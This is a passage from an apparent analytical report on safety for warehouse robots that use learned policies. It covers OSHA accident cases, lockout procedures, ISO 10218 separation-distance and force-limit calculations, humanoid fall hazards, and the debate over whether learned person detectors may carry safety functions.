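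Records of non-fatal injuries are less specific about what people were doing. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, mainly causing finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused leg and foot fractures. OSHA's manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, adjustment or repair rather than during normal operation.

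Workers may also be injured near a robot when no fault has brought them there. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that about 76% of claims involved robot arms in a workspace shared with people, where being near the robot was part of the normal job. About 21% of the claims were for overexertion and similar strain, compared with 58% for contact with objects and equipment.

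Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional machines, mostly in factories. Manufacturing accounted for 32 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and 355 of the 369 South Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 covered in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Of 20 cases from 2019 to 2024 listed under the keyword "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, only one has the industry code for general warehousing. Injury records seldom include the kind of software that controlled a machine, and none of the cases below is identified as involving a learned policy. These cases are evidence of what happens when people approach stopped machines, but they can't show whether learned robots injure people more or less often than other robots.

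### How a stopped machine starts again

The case reports are most useful for showing how these accidents happen. In several, the worker removed what was keeping the machine still. In 1987, a machine that stacked bags of sugar on pallets stopped because of a jam. According to OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly*, the worker moved a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking a light beam, and the machine started up and crushed him. OSHA's manual describes a technician who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began working again, and the robot resumed its program and struck the technician.

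Two workers died in similar accidents when a machine moved while they were fixing a problem. OSHA's *Employee killed when caught in palletizer* describes a forklift operator who, in 1990, opened a home-made gate to straighten an empty pallet and tripped an electric eye, which sent the pallet elevator up. In 1996, according to OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift*, a worker entered a soft-drink palletizer through the one opening without an *interlock*, a switch that stops the machine when a gate opens. He was clearing a jam when the computer tried to reset its cycle and the pallet lift came down on him.

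Engineers designing learned robots should take these cases seriously, because an end-to-end policy keeps producing movements unless something outside it stops it. If a robot has stalled over a stuck bag and a worker pulls the bag free, the camera image changes, and the robot's next movement may be completely different. The bag would play the same role as the one that blocked the light beam in 1987, but the worker would find it harder to see the connection between the bag and the robot's movement.

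Other accidents happen when somebody tests a repair. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's account of a 2018 death. A worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the equipment, and watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area and the robot killed him. A worker would learn even less from watching a few cycles of a warehouse robot. According to OSHA's manual, a robot's movements are predictable if the items and surroundings stay the same. In a warehouse, both keep changing.

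A worker who is holding a robot's controls can still be hurt by it. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a worker who was checking settings inside a robot cell in 1994. He apparently activated the robot by accident as he bent over a wheel, and it crushed and killed him.

A worker fixing one machine can also be injured by another. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* covers a 2021 accident in which a worker was repairing an automated vehicle when a second one drove its forks into his leg. Layne describes a case closer to warehouse robotics, in which a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

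Such accidents have continued on conventional equipment. In 2016, a worker entered a robot's workspace to clear a jam, and the robot became energized and pinned him against the machine (RecallCheck, *The Libman Company*). In 2024, a palletizer at a cheese factory killed an operator who may have gone in to adjust a crooked box (The Machine Record, *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*).

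### Isolating the energy before entry

The main protection against a machine starting unexpectedly is *lockout*. A worker cuts off the machine's energy with a device such as a disconnect switch and locks the switch off so nobody can turn it back on by mistake. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) applies to servicing and maintenance wherever an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could harm employees.

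A stop button, a gate switch or a pause command on a screen doesn't count as lockout. These devices act through the machine's control circuit, so a fault or a new command could restart the machine. OSHA stated in the Federal Register (2019) that using such devices to control energy during servicing doesn't comply with its lockout rule. The rule dates from 1989 and may change. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that OSHA planned to propose an update by November 2026. The update would probably cover computer-based controls.

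Before anyone enters a workcell, workers have to do more than cut the electricity to one arm. A Vulcan Pick workcell has five robot arms as well as conveyors, and compressed air moves the folding plate below the compartments. The stowing robot's arm rides on a gantry that can hold it well above the floor. Workers therefore have to lower or support whatever could fall, release the air pressure, and make sure that no mobile robot can bring in another pod. An arm without power may also lose its suction and drop whatever it is holding.

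OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* guidance allows an exception for some minor servicing during production, but only where proper guards cover the danger zones. A worker taking a returned item from a conveyor behind a barrier might qualify. Reaching past a paused arm would not be comparable, even for two seconds.

Workers can diagnose some faults only with the power on. OSHA's manual says the robot should then be in manual mode, moving no faster than 250 mm per second. The worker holds an *enabling device*, a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, which people tend to do when frightened. For a learned robot, manual mode should also disconnect the policy, so the arm moves only when the worker commands it.

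### Restarting

Before a restart, everyone has to leave the cell, taking their tools and any fallen items with them. Each person then removes their own lock, so the power can't come back while someone is still inside. Once the gate is closed, a worker starts the robot from outside the cell, with a full view of it. Restoring the power should not by itself make anything move. In one case in OSHA's manual, an assembly robot struck a maintenance worker's hand after a colleague accidentally tripped a power switch.

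A remote operator shouldn't be able to skip any of these steps. If the cameras don't cover the whole cell, a person could be inside but out of view. The locks and the gate should therefore block a remote restart, even when other robots are waiting for the operator.

After a worker steps in, a robot with a learned policy should also discard its tracked object positions and any unfinished action chunk, because the worker has probably moved things and made both out of date. It should then take new pictures and start from a known position. If the worker has left the compartment in an unusual arrangement, the safest choice may be to skip that task and release the pod.

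### Ladders and strain

The case for automation is that these robots also remove dangerous and tiring work. Hudson and colleagues found that people stow many small items quickly but slow down for large items, low compartments that make them crouch, and top compartments that require a step ladder. They estimate that using robots only for the top rows would make human stowers 4.5% faster overall and remove the need for step ladders.

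This benefit is plausible because avoiding ladders removes the risk of falling from them. But the estimate covers speed and ladder use, not measured injuries. It is also based on robots doing all the top-row stowing, whereas the robots in the trial only prioritized those rows.

If every successful stow went to a top row, a robot would complete about 23 overhead stows for each item it dropped on the floor. Whether that makes the warehouse safer depends on how people collect the dropped items. A worker who picks up ten items once an hour faces little risk beyond bending and tripping if the power is locked off, but the same visit could be fatal if it isn't. A few such accidents might outweigh many avoided falls by workers. A fair comparison would count all injuries per million items, including technicians' injuries, before and after the robots arrived.

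The comparison would also have to include picking. A person stowing by hand can often choose a lower compartment, but a person picking has to reach the ordered item wherever it is, so robots that fill the top rows create more overhead picks later. Vulcan Pick's arms can reach the top of the pods, but when its software rejects a top-shelf request, a person at a manual station may still need the ladder.

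## Safeguards for people near the robot: distance, speed, force and stopping

Lockout protects a technician while a machine's power is off. When the power is on, a warehouse can protect people by keeping them out of the robot's space, stopping the robot when they enter it, keeping the robot far enough away from them, or limiting how hard it can hit them. All of these methods rely on *safety functions*, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers design and assess *safety-rated* equipment under a functional-safety standard to meet a stated, very low rate of dangerous failure.

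The policy that moves the arm usually has no such rating, so the safeguards have to work even if the policy outputs the worst movement the arm can physically make.

### The standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and new editions of both its parts came out in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is for manufacturers. It treats a robot as an incomplete machine, which is reasonable because the danger also depends on the gripper, the load and nearby objects such as shelves. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* is for integrators, the companies that turn an arm into a working cell. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the US and Canada base their national standards on ISO 10218.

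Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, Class 1 is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their controls have to meet less strict requirements. Class 2 covers all other industrial robots, which should be the vast majority.

Part 2 now includes the rules for robots that share space with people, which were previously in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. It covers three kinds of collaboration: guiding the robot by hand, keeping a distance from it (*speed and separation monitoring*) and allowing only gentle contact (*power and force limiting*). The annex on separation distance is normative, so a workcell that uses speed and separation monitoring has to follow it to conform to the standard. The annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it offers guidance.

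Part 2 covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards of the platform driving around. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. Drain cleaner is often a strong base, so an integrator whose robot handles it can't assume that following the standard addresses the risk of a leak.

### Fences, gates and stops

A fence is the simplest safeguard because it doesn't have to detect anything. But pods, totes and people have to get through it, so gates have interlocks, and openings for goods often have a *light curtain*, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks one.

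A pod breaks the beams too, so the controller has to ignore the curtain while a pod passes through, which is called *muting*. If muting lasts too long, or a person walks in beside the pod, the curtain provides no protection. Part 2 has separate clauses on muting, on keeping people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space, and on restarting, since a worker may be behind a pod when a colleague shuts the gate.

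Safeguards also have to be far enough from the danger that the robot can stop before a person reaches it. The standard for this distance, ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, has long used 1.6 metres per second as the speed of a walking person. If a robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop after someone breaks a light curtain's beam, that person walks 0.64 m, so the curtain has to be at least that far from the moving parts, plus an allowance for reaching. If a heavy gantry took two seconds to stop, the distance would be 3.2 m plus the allowance. Few warehouses have that much room to spare, so an integrator would probably fit a lock that keeps the gate shut until the gantry has stopped.

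A fence may also have to contain goods that the robot drops. If a suction cup loses its grip on a parcel while moving horizontally at 2 m/s, 2 m above the floor, the parcel travels about 1.3 m sideways before it lands.

A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a button, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a *protective stop*. Stops also differ in whether and when they cut the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the robot has halted, so the robot can resume quickly once a passing worker has gone, but a safety-rated monitor has to check that the robot stays still.

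### Speed and separation monitoring

Without a fence, the robot has to slow down or stop early enough that it never reaches a person while moving dangerously. Sensors measure the distance from the person to the nearest part of the robot, and the controller stops the robot if the distance falls below

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

Here vₕ is the speed of the person towards the robot, and vᵣ is the speed of the robot towards the person. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person is close enough that the robot must stop until it starts to brake. Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it. Zₕ and Zᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

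In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The last three values in this table are invented but reasonable allowances.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
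| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Reach into the monitored area | | 0.20 m |
| Error in the person's position | | 0.10 m |
| Error in the robot's position | | 0.05 m |
| Total | | 1.24 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking, which the robot can't control. The allowance for reach depends heavily on the sensor. A scanner mounted near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm, and for such cases the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 required an allowance of at least 0.85 m, which would raise the total to 1.89 m.

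If the sensors take another 0.3 seconds to detect the person, the person and the robot move 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 m closer in that time, at their combined speed of 2.6 m/s. This raises the required separation to 2.02 m and makes the area of the circle around the robot that people must stay out of more than two and a half times as large.

A safety stop shouldn't wait for a slow learned policy. With *Pre-VLA*'s check, decisions took 1.1 seconds on average. If that were the reaction time instead of 0.1 seconds, the robot would have to stay 2.6 m farther from people.

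Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s, with the same braking force, cuts its stopping time to 0.075 seconds and the required distance to 0.66 m. A robot can therefore slow down when a person is some way off and stop only if they come closer, which interrupts its work less often than stopping whenever someone enters a single large zone.

The formula doesn't account for objects that come off the robot. In the example, the robot stops with 0.35 m to spare if there are no measurement errors and nobody reaches out. A parcel that came off the suction cup at 1.0 m/s from a height of 2 m would travel 0.64 m horizontally before hitting the floor. A controlled stop that keeps the arm from hitting someone could therefore still let the parcel hit them, unless the grip can withstand the braking.

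Safety sensors can also be mounted in the building instead of on the robot. NVIDIA, which sells a safety computer for robots, describes an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. In NVIDIA's design, cameras in the building monitor the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is empty, a controller mutes the forklift's own safety system so it can work at full speed. The controller switches that system back on when a worker steps into the area, or when a light fails and the camera images become unreliable.

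NVIDIA's conclusion that "safety and productivity are no longer in tension" is too strong. While the onboard system is muted, the cameras are the main protection, and anyone already inside the trailer when muting begins is safe only if the system has kept track of them. The certification body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but that is much weaker evidence of safety than measurements of injuries or near misses in working warehouses.

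### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring and assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. The highest permitted speed is then

v = F / √(μ × k)

where F is the force limit for that part of the body, k is its stiffness, and μ is the effective mass of the collision:

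μ = 1 / (1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ)

Here mₕ is the effective mass of the body part. The robot's effective mass, mᵣ, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole mass of its load, including the gripper. The formula for v comes from setting the energy of the collision, ½μv², equal to the energy stored in the spring, F²/(2k).

The 2016 document sets a force limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest, and gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The next table applies these values to an arm with 20 kg of moving parts. An integrator today should instead use the values in the annex to the 2025 standard.

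| | Load of 1 kg | Load of 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the robot | 11 kg | 20 kg |
| Effective mass of the collision | 8.6 kg | 13.3 kg |
| Highest permitted speed | 0.60 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

Suppose the control software records the load as 1 kg when it is really 10 kg. The arm moves at 0.60 m/s and hits someone's chest with about 348 newtons, 24% over the limit, even though every part of the robot is working as intended. The recorded weight could be wrong because the product record is wrong, the robot picked the wrong item, or two items came out together, as happened in about 2% of Vulcan Pick's attempted extractions.

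Contact detection can also suffer when the load differs from the value the software is set for. Some arms estimate outside forces by subtracting the expected effect of gravity from what their motors or sensors measure. An unexpected 9 kg adds a pull of 88 newtons, which may register as a collision. If engineers raise the threshold to prevent these false stops, the arm may also push harder against a person before it reacts. A heavier load also takes longer to brake, so a separation distance calculated for a lighter one would be too short. Part 2 has a clause on setting the payload, which in a warehouse changes with every pick.

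The model assumes that the body part can move away. A free hand does so easily because its effective mass is only 0.6 kg, and the 2016 values allow the arm with the 1 kg load to hit it at about 1.4 m/s. A hand resting against a shelf can't move away, and treating it as immovable lowers the permitted speed to about 0.3 m/s. The force limit also halves, from 280 to 140 newtons, if the contact lasts longer than half a second, so an arm that has trapped a hand against one of a pod's many edges has to stop pushing as well as stop moving.

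Force limits vary a lot between parts of the body. Amazon's stowing gripper squeezes items with 80 newtons, which is below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand but above the 65-newton limit for a face.

Limits on force also aren't enough if the contact area is small. A force of 140 newtons spread over a 50 cm² pad produces a pressure of 2.8 N/cm². Through the corner of a rigid box, with an area of 0.25 cm², the same force produces 560 N/cm², above the 2016 limit of 120 N/cm² for sustained pressure on the breastbone. An integrator who tests only the bare gripper therefore learns little about the danger when the robot is holding a garden tool. A hot item can burn someone at any speed and under the lightest touch, and a crushed lithium-ion cell can heat up while it is still in the gripper.

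Impact forces are also at issue in a lawsuit against Figure, the humanoid maker. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the company, alleges that Figure fired him days after he made documented safety complaints, CNBC reported in November 2025. According to the lawsuit, Gruendel had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. The lawsuit also describes impact tests with forces twenty times the pain threshold. Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

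These are allegations, not a court's findings. In the contact model, force is proportional to speed, so if the twentyfold figure is right, the same robot would have to move at a twentieth of the tested speed to stay below the threshold. A robot that slow would be of little use, so strong, heavy robots mostly depend on distance from people for safety.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop button that cuts the power is a good safeguard for a conveyor, but if a robot is holding up a load or itself, cutting the power can injure someone by letting the load or the robot fall.

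When a vacuum pump loses power, a valve and a small vacuum reservoir can keep a suction gripper from dropping its load immediately, perhaps giving people enough time to get clear, but they don't help much with a porous bag. A category 1 stop that lowers the item before cutting power may be safer, but only if nobody is in the arm's path.

Many arms have brakes that engage when the power goes off so that the arm doesn't collapse, but these brakes can also keep a person pinned against a rack. Part 2 therefore has clauses on moving a robot without drive power, covering both the design of the cell and its instructions. Rescuers also need to know what the arm will do when they release the brakes, because a raised arm may drop onto the person they are trying to free. Programming the robot to back off slightly after contact can prevent trapping, provided nobody is behind it.

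A legged robot needs power to stay upright. Agility Robotics describes learning this in *Built for the Real World*. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Later they put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. In this type of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

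Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, so a fall that lowered its centre of gravity by 0.8 m would release about 1,000 joules, nearly twenty times the energy of Vulcan Pick's heaviest item falling from the top of a pod. A falling robot could also reach someone it had stopped short of. Earlier Digits were about 1.75 m tall, so one that stopped 1.24 m from a person, as in the worked example, could still topple onto them. For a legged robot, the separation distance should therefore include the length of a fall unless the designers can show that it won't fall.

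A standing legged robot isn't in a safe state if it needs power and working software to stay upright. Sitting is much closer to a safe state, because the robot can then lose power without falling far.

### How Digit 5 responds to people

Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people. It responds to them by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position," according to an Agility press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot lowers itself when a person comes round a corner. Claims Journal reports that the robot also gives visible and audible signals when it is about to move.

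Lowering itself is a sensible response to the risk of falling, but it takes time and the robot has to keep its balance on the way down. Suppose it reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs two seconds to sit. A person walking towards it covers about 3.4 m in that time. This may be no problem in a long aisle, but at a blind corner the person may first appear at half that distance and reach the robot while it is still on its way down. Agility could make the robot slow down before corners or put sensors in the building. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with the company FORT Robotics on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors, and on a handheld device for stopping it.

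Agility doesn't appear to have published a safety rating for the whole function, from detecting a person to stopping or sitting. Several published approvals and ratings sound as though they might fill this gap:

- Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller on an earlier Digit provides functions that meet performance level d, the second highest of five levels. This applies to the controller's functions on that model and doesn't show how reliably Digit 5 detects people.
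- An earlier Digit passed a field evaluation by a test laboratory that OSHA recognises. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* presents this as proof that Digit is ready for real-world use, but acknowledges that such evaluations are specific to one site. The robots that Agility had deployed also worked behind barriers.
- Digit 5 uses NVIDIA's safety computer to detect people. NVIDIA describes the computer's safety hardware as capable of meeting a demanding industrial safety level. A capable computer doesn't give a rating to the sensors, the detection model or the movement that follows.

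NVIDIA also writes that its inspection laboratory is examining Digit's safety software and AI components "before final third-party certification." The laboratory is accredited, but it inspects products built on NVIDIA's own platform, so the independent certificate will be much stronger evidence. Until that certificate is available, Agility appears to have a plausible design that it hasn't yet publicly shown to be safe.

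There is also no finished standard for certifying walking robots. According to ISO's proposal for one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, with further rounds of comment and approval to come. It covers only the robots, and a second part on integrating them into a workplace will follow.

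The timing is awkward because early access to Digit 5 starts in mid-2027. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, likewise argues that the standards for humanoids working without fences are far from ready. Buyers may have to rely on a site-specific risk assessment and on parts of standards written for other machines. Agility is helping write the new standard. It brings useful experience but also has an interest in what the standard requires.

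On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and another on electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so the requirements themselves are still some time away.

### What a learned policy changes

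A learned policy changes little when the robot works behind a fence, because opening the gate stops the arm whatever software is moving it. It creates difficulties when people and the robot share space, because the usual safety calculations assume that the integrator knows how the robot will move and what it will be holding.

A conventional robot repeats its path, so the integrator can find the places where it might trap a hand and measure the force there. With a learned policy, the robot may take a path that nobody has measured, so the integrator has to set limits that hold for any movement, such as a maximum speed and a boundary that the arm can't cross. A safety-rated controller has to enforce these limits independently of the policy.

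These worst-case limits require more space around the robot. When a fixed program moves the arm away from the walkway, the arm's speed towards people is zero or less for that part of the cycle, but if a policy might swing the arm round at any moment, the integrator has to assume the highest speed at which the arm could approach. In the worked example, doubling the robot's speed from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s with the same braking force doubles the stopping time and increases the separation distance from 1.24 to 2.27 m.

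A policy trained without these limits will also keep triggering protective stops, which interrupt the pick and may shake the load loose. Engineers can reduce the number of stops by training the policy with the limits switched on, or by adding a safety filter that changes a proposed movement only as much as needed to keep it within the limits. The robot still needs the safety-rated controller in case the filter fails.

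New objects affect both formulas. If the robot grips a 60 cm carton by one end, the carton may stick out most of that distance towards a person. A separation distance measured from the gripper would then be about half what the integrator intended. Mass is easier to handle. The robot can lift each item slowly, weigh it with a force sensor, and speed up only if the weight matches the record, which would also catch many cases where it has picked up more than one item. Or the integrator can assume the heaviest load that the arm can carry. In the contact example, this would limit every movement to 0.48 m/s, so the arm would carry 1 kg items 20% more slowly than necessary. Sharpness is harder to measure, and screening out sharp goods before they reach a shared area is probably more reliable than using a camera to recognise every exposed blade.

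These cautious assumptions make the robot stop more often. If people pass it 60 times an hour and each pass stops it for ten seconds, it stands still for ten minutes of every hour. A supervisor who has to meet a quota may then shrink the monitored zone, tape over a sensor or wedge a gate switch. No one is hurt the first hundred times, and the robot looks more productive. This is one of the clearest ways poor reliability can become a safety problem, and a sensor with a higher safety rating does not prevent it.

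Warnings can also lose their effect when they sound too often. In MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist*, Jim Ryan compares a buzzer that sounds at every corner to a car alarm that nobody pays attention to any more. Ryan has a commercial interest, since his company sells collision alarms for forklift traffic, but the point applies to a humanoid that signals every time it is about to move.

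The better remedy is to give people fewer reasons to come close. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, according to the same article, recommends separating pedestrians and vehicles wherever reasonably practicable, with dedicated routes and physical barriers. Moving a walkway 2 m further from the robot removes most of the stops in these examples, and nobody has an incentive to bypass this safeguard.

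## Whether a learned model may carry a safety function

A safety laser scanner can stop a robot when something comes too close, but it can't tell a worker from a pallet. A learned model can often make that distinction from camera images, which might let a robot keep working as pallets go past and stop only for people. Engineers and safety specialists disagree about whether anyone's protection should depend on such a model.

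A model *carries* a safety function if its mistakes alone can remove a protection people rely on. A learned person detector carries one if nothing else would stop the robot, but a picking policy behind an interlocked fence doesn't, because the interlock protects people.

### The argument for separation

The argument for keeping safety and learning apart has two premises:

1. A safety function needs a demonstrated, very low rate of dangerous failure.
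2. Nobody can currently demonstrate such a rate for a learned model in open conditions, where people, goods and lighting keep changing.

If both are true, people's protection must not depend on a learned model.

Performance level d, a common requirement for robots' safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose people pass a robot 60 times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. A detector would then have to miss fewer than one person in 60 million. One that found 99.99% of people would miss somebody about once a week if the robot worked round the clock.

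EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that blind corners, misplaced ladders, changing light and workers wearing headphones create situations that nobody can list in advance. Nobody fully understands how a learned safety system would behave in all of them, so it has no true fail-safe, and after an accident nobody may be able to explain its decision. The article recommends a separate safety layer that follows defined, verifiable logic. This layer monitors distance, speed and emergency conditions, and must work even when the navigation model interprets the scene incorrectly. AI can still plan routes and steer around congestion.

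The article also compares a learned safety system to a chatbot that invents facts, except that the error would move a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle. The comparison is loose because a person detector doesn't compose answers, and once trained it normally gives the same output for the same image. The difficulty is that it may give different outputs for two images that look almost identical to a person, and engineers can't test every image. *Certified robustness*, a proof that small changes in the input can't make the output unsafe, would help, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the open problems for robot movements.

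### Objections and replies

One objection to the first premise is that a conventional rating covers less than it seems to, since it mainly describes how rarely a fault makes the equipment fail dangerously. A scanner near the floor can work perfectly and still not detect an arm reaching over its beam. Defenders of separation can reply that engineers know about this gap and add distance to allow for it, whereas the gaps in a learned detector aren't known in advance. That reply is good for an outstretched arm but poor for hazards the scanner can't measure at all, such as a leaking can, because adding distance to the formula doesn't account for them.

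Another objection is that warehouses accept human forklift drivers, although nobody demonstrates a failure rate for each driver. If a learned detector halved the number of collisions, refusing to use it for lack of proof would lead to injuries it could have prevented. But people adapt to safeguards. Workers who stay clear of a vehicle they distrust may walk in front of one they expect to stop, and a manager may take down a barrier that no longer seems necessary. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would probably help if a company added it to a barrier, but could do harm if it replaced the barrier.

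The second premise depends on conditions being open, and operators can make them less open. A fixed camera above a loading bay always views the same floor from the same angle, under lamps that the operator controls. The operator can also require everyone there to wear a bright vest. Testing a detector for one such bay is much easier than testing it for a whole warehouse. However, the detector may still miss a visiting driver without a vest, or somebody crouching behind a pallet.

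Engineers could also use two detectors. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in a million. But if 1% of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a pallet that hides the person from both cameras, both will miss about 11 people in a million. Two models trained on similar images probably share more than 1% of their misses.

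These replies support the second premise for now, but the conclusion is narrower than EHS Today's headline. The argument rules out designs in which a model's mistake can remove people's protection, but not those in which the model can only add protection, for example by stopping the robot when the scanner would have let it continue.

### What simple sensors leave uncovered

Simple sensors can't detect some dangers, and they stop robots when there is no danger. The case for using learned models starts from these two shortcomings.

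EHS Today describes an example of the first. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and the chemicals spread across the floor. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot was operating normally, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. The article reasonably uses this accident to argue for a risk assessment at each site. The accident also shows a limit of separation, because a scanner with the highest possible rating would not have prevented it.

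The warehouse could also keep aerosols away from the robot without a learned model, by flagging them in its product records. Image recognition helps mainly when the record is wrong or a can has already started to leak.

Falling loads are a better case for learning. A scanner measures distance and can't predict that a carton is about to slip out of a gripper. A learned model might detect the slip early enough for the robot to lower the carton. Such a model can be useful without a safety rating, because a missed slip leaves people no worse off than they were without the model, provided nobody has removed a barrier because the model is there.

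Needless stops are the more contentious problem. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) describes the traditional rule, under which a robot shuts down whenever a person gets too close, as safe but bad for productivity. NVIDIA wants robots to make quick decisions in these situations instead of stopping.

### Combining learned detection with conventional sensors

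Whether a learned detector adds or removes protection depends on how engineers combine it with the scanner. In this invented example, a scanner fails to stop the robot for one person in a million and stops it needlessly for 20% of passing pallets. A learned detector misses one person in 1,000 and mistakes 2% of pallets for people. The table assumes that the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

| The robot stops if | People missed | Needless stops for pallets |
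|---|---|---|
| the scanner detects something | 1 in a million | 20% |
| either sensor detects something | 1 in a billion | 21.6% |
| both sensors detect something | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% |

Stopping the robot when either sensor reacts adds protection and loses a little more time. The one-in-a-billion figure is unreliable, though, because real errors are rarely unrelated. Stopping only when both react removes nearly all the needless stops, but the robot is then only about as good at detecting people as the learned model. Engineers can get this productivity gain only by letting the model overrule the scanner, which the argument for separation rules out.

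Another arrangement gets part of the gain by avoiding some stops, without making anyone's safety depend on the learned model. When the learned detector spots somebody several metres away, the robot slows down. A safety-rated controller measures the robot's actual speed and shrinks the stopping zone only once the robot is slow, which in the earlier worked example reduced the distance from 1.24 m to 0.66 m. If the detector misses the person, the robot doesn't slow down, the larger zone still applies, and the scanner stops the robot as usual.

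That doesn't help the trailer-loading forklift in NVIDIA's example, because the walls of a trailer are always close. Halos for Robotics, a platform that NVIDIA (2026) announced on June 22, includes the fixed cameras that can mute the forklift's own safety system. A learned model detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. A fixed set of rules, running on a processor separate from the AI, determines whether to stop, slow down or mute.

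NVIDIA also includes a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If the monitor finds any of these problems, the system returns to the conventional protection. This fallback is the best feature of the design, but it works only if the monitor recognises the problem, and a detector can miss a person even in an ordinary image.

The software that merges the camera reports passes on only those above a high confidence threshold and discards any that arrive late. Discarding a doubtful or late report is cautious when the report would allow muting, but not when it shows that a worker has just walked in. Even a doubtful or late sighting of a person should switch the forklift's safety system back on. Developers can change these settings, so an integrator should test how the software handles such sightings.

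Neither NVIDIA nor Agility appears to have published a miss rate for its person detection in a working warehouse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forklift makes 100 muted trips a day at one dock door, somebody is in the loading area on one trip in 100, and the system misses one such person in 1,000. A muted forklift would then work near an undetected person once every 1,000 days on average, or once every 20 days at a site with 50 such doors. Most of these occasions would end harmlessly, but a site manager would need the real numbers to judge the risk.

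Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV Rheinland was still examining the platform's computer, software and sensor connections at launch for "functional safety certification readiness". KION Group, a large forklift maker, is among the companies building on the fixed-camera design.

### How a safety filter works

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function* to decide how much to change a policy's proposed movement. The function, h, assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

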